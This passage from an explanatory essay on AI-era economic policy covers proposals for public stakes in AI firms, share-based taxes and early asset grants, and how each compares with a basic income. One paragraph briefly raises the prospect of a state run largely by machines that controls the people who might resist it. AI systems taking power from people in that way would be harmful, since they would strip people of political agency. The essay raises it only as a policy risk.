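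Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69 percent of survey respondents supported forcing AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund. Roll Call still thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, President Trump had also become more open to public stakes that month. He told reporters that partnership with the public "would be a beautiful thing", but did not say how large the stakes should be.

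OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives the range as 1 to 5 percent, with no taxpayer money involved. Based on the value of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025, a 5 percent stake would have been worth roughly $32 billion, or less than $100 per American. Syed and colleagues also propose stakes of 1 to 5 percent, but from every firm that receives major public research grants, computing or contracts.

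*美国版“AI全民红利”*, a Chinese news report by Bao from June 2026, covers two further cases. The US government had agreed to take a stake of up to 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and Kim Yong-beom, a senior South Korean official, had suggested a "citizen dividend" funded by unusually high AI profits.

The legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz have argued for taxes that firms pay in shares, according to the review *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Critics object to any government ownership. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that it would bring the government and AI companies closer together and could lead to mass surveillance, Bao reports. A government that relied on AI profits might also hesitate to regulate the companies that earned them. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are very different from the industries that finance funds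 like Norway's. Oil companies, for instance, cannot move Norway's oil fields to another country to avoid sharing the profits.

None of these stakes would protect people from AI-owned firms that appeared later, unless the scheme covered new firms too. A stake in an existing firm can also shrink. If the company issued 5 percent more shares each year and the fund bought none, a 50 percent stake would fall to about 31 percent after ten years.

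### A state that no longer needs workers

All of these policies depend on a state that acts for people even when it no longer needs their work or their taxes. A tax on AI returns might have to survive decades of elections and lobbying while the AI owners who wanted to repeal it grew richer. A basic income is especially vulnerable, because the government can weaken it without abolishing it by letting the payments fall behind the cost of living.

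Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already supports many people who do little or no paid work, especially the elderly. That is encouraging, but today's workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, while the owners of robots may never expect to need a basic income.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep political power after losing their economic role if enough of them could still cause serious disruption. Kulveit replied that a state run largely by machines would be less vulnerable to weapons that mainly harm humans, and would have more reason to control the people who might use them. Relying on the threat of disruption would also make everyone less safe.

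Handing out assets early would reduce the need for continuing support. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that the government permanently ended a basic income, the program would have a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If the yearly chance that the government confiscated people's shares were 0.5 percent, they would have a 78 percent chance of still owning them after 50 years. These numbers are invented, but the risk of confiscation is set lower because the state would have to act openly against millions of owners, whereas it could end a basic income just by not paying it.

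Such assets would need limits on selling, because people without wages would be tempted to sell them to cover living expenses. Someone who received $100,000, earned 5 percent a year and spent $20,000 a year would have nothing left after about six years. Trammell and Patel think a maximum spending rate might be necessary for this reason. The limits would also have to cover borrowing, or people could borrow against their future dividends and spend the loan. And the assets should be a share of the whole market, updated as the market changes, so that people aren't left holding only companies that newer ones have replaced.

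People with such assets would still need courts to uphold their property rights, and those whose dividends were too small to live on would still need help. But if a government gave people the assets before wages collapsed, the assets could grow while people lived on their pay. If returns were 15 percent a year, giving people the same stake ten years later would cost about four times as much. Korinek and Lockwood list basic capital and public wealth funds among the steps to take before labor loses its importance.
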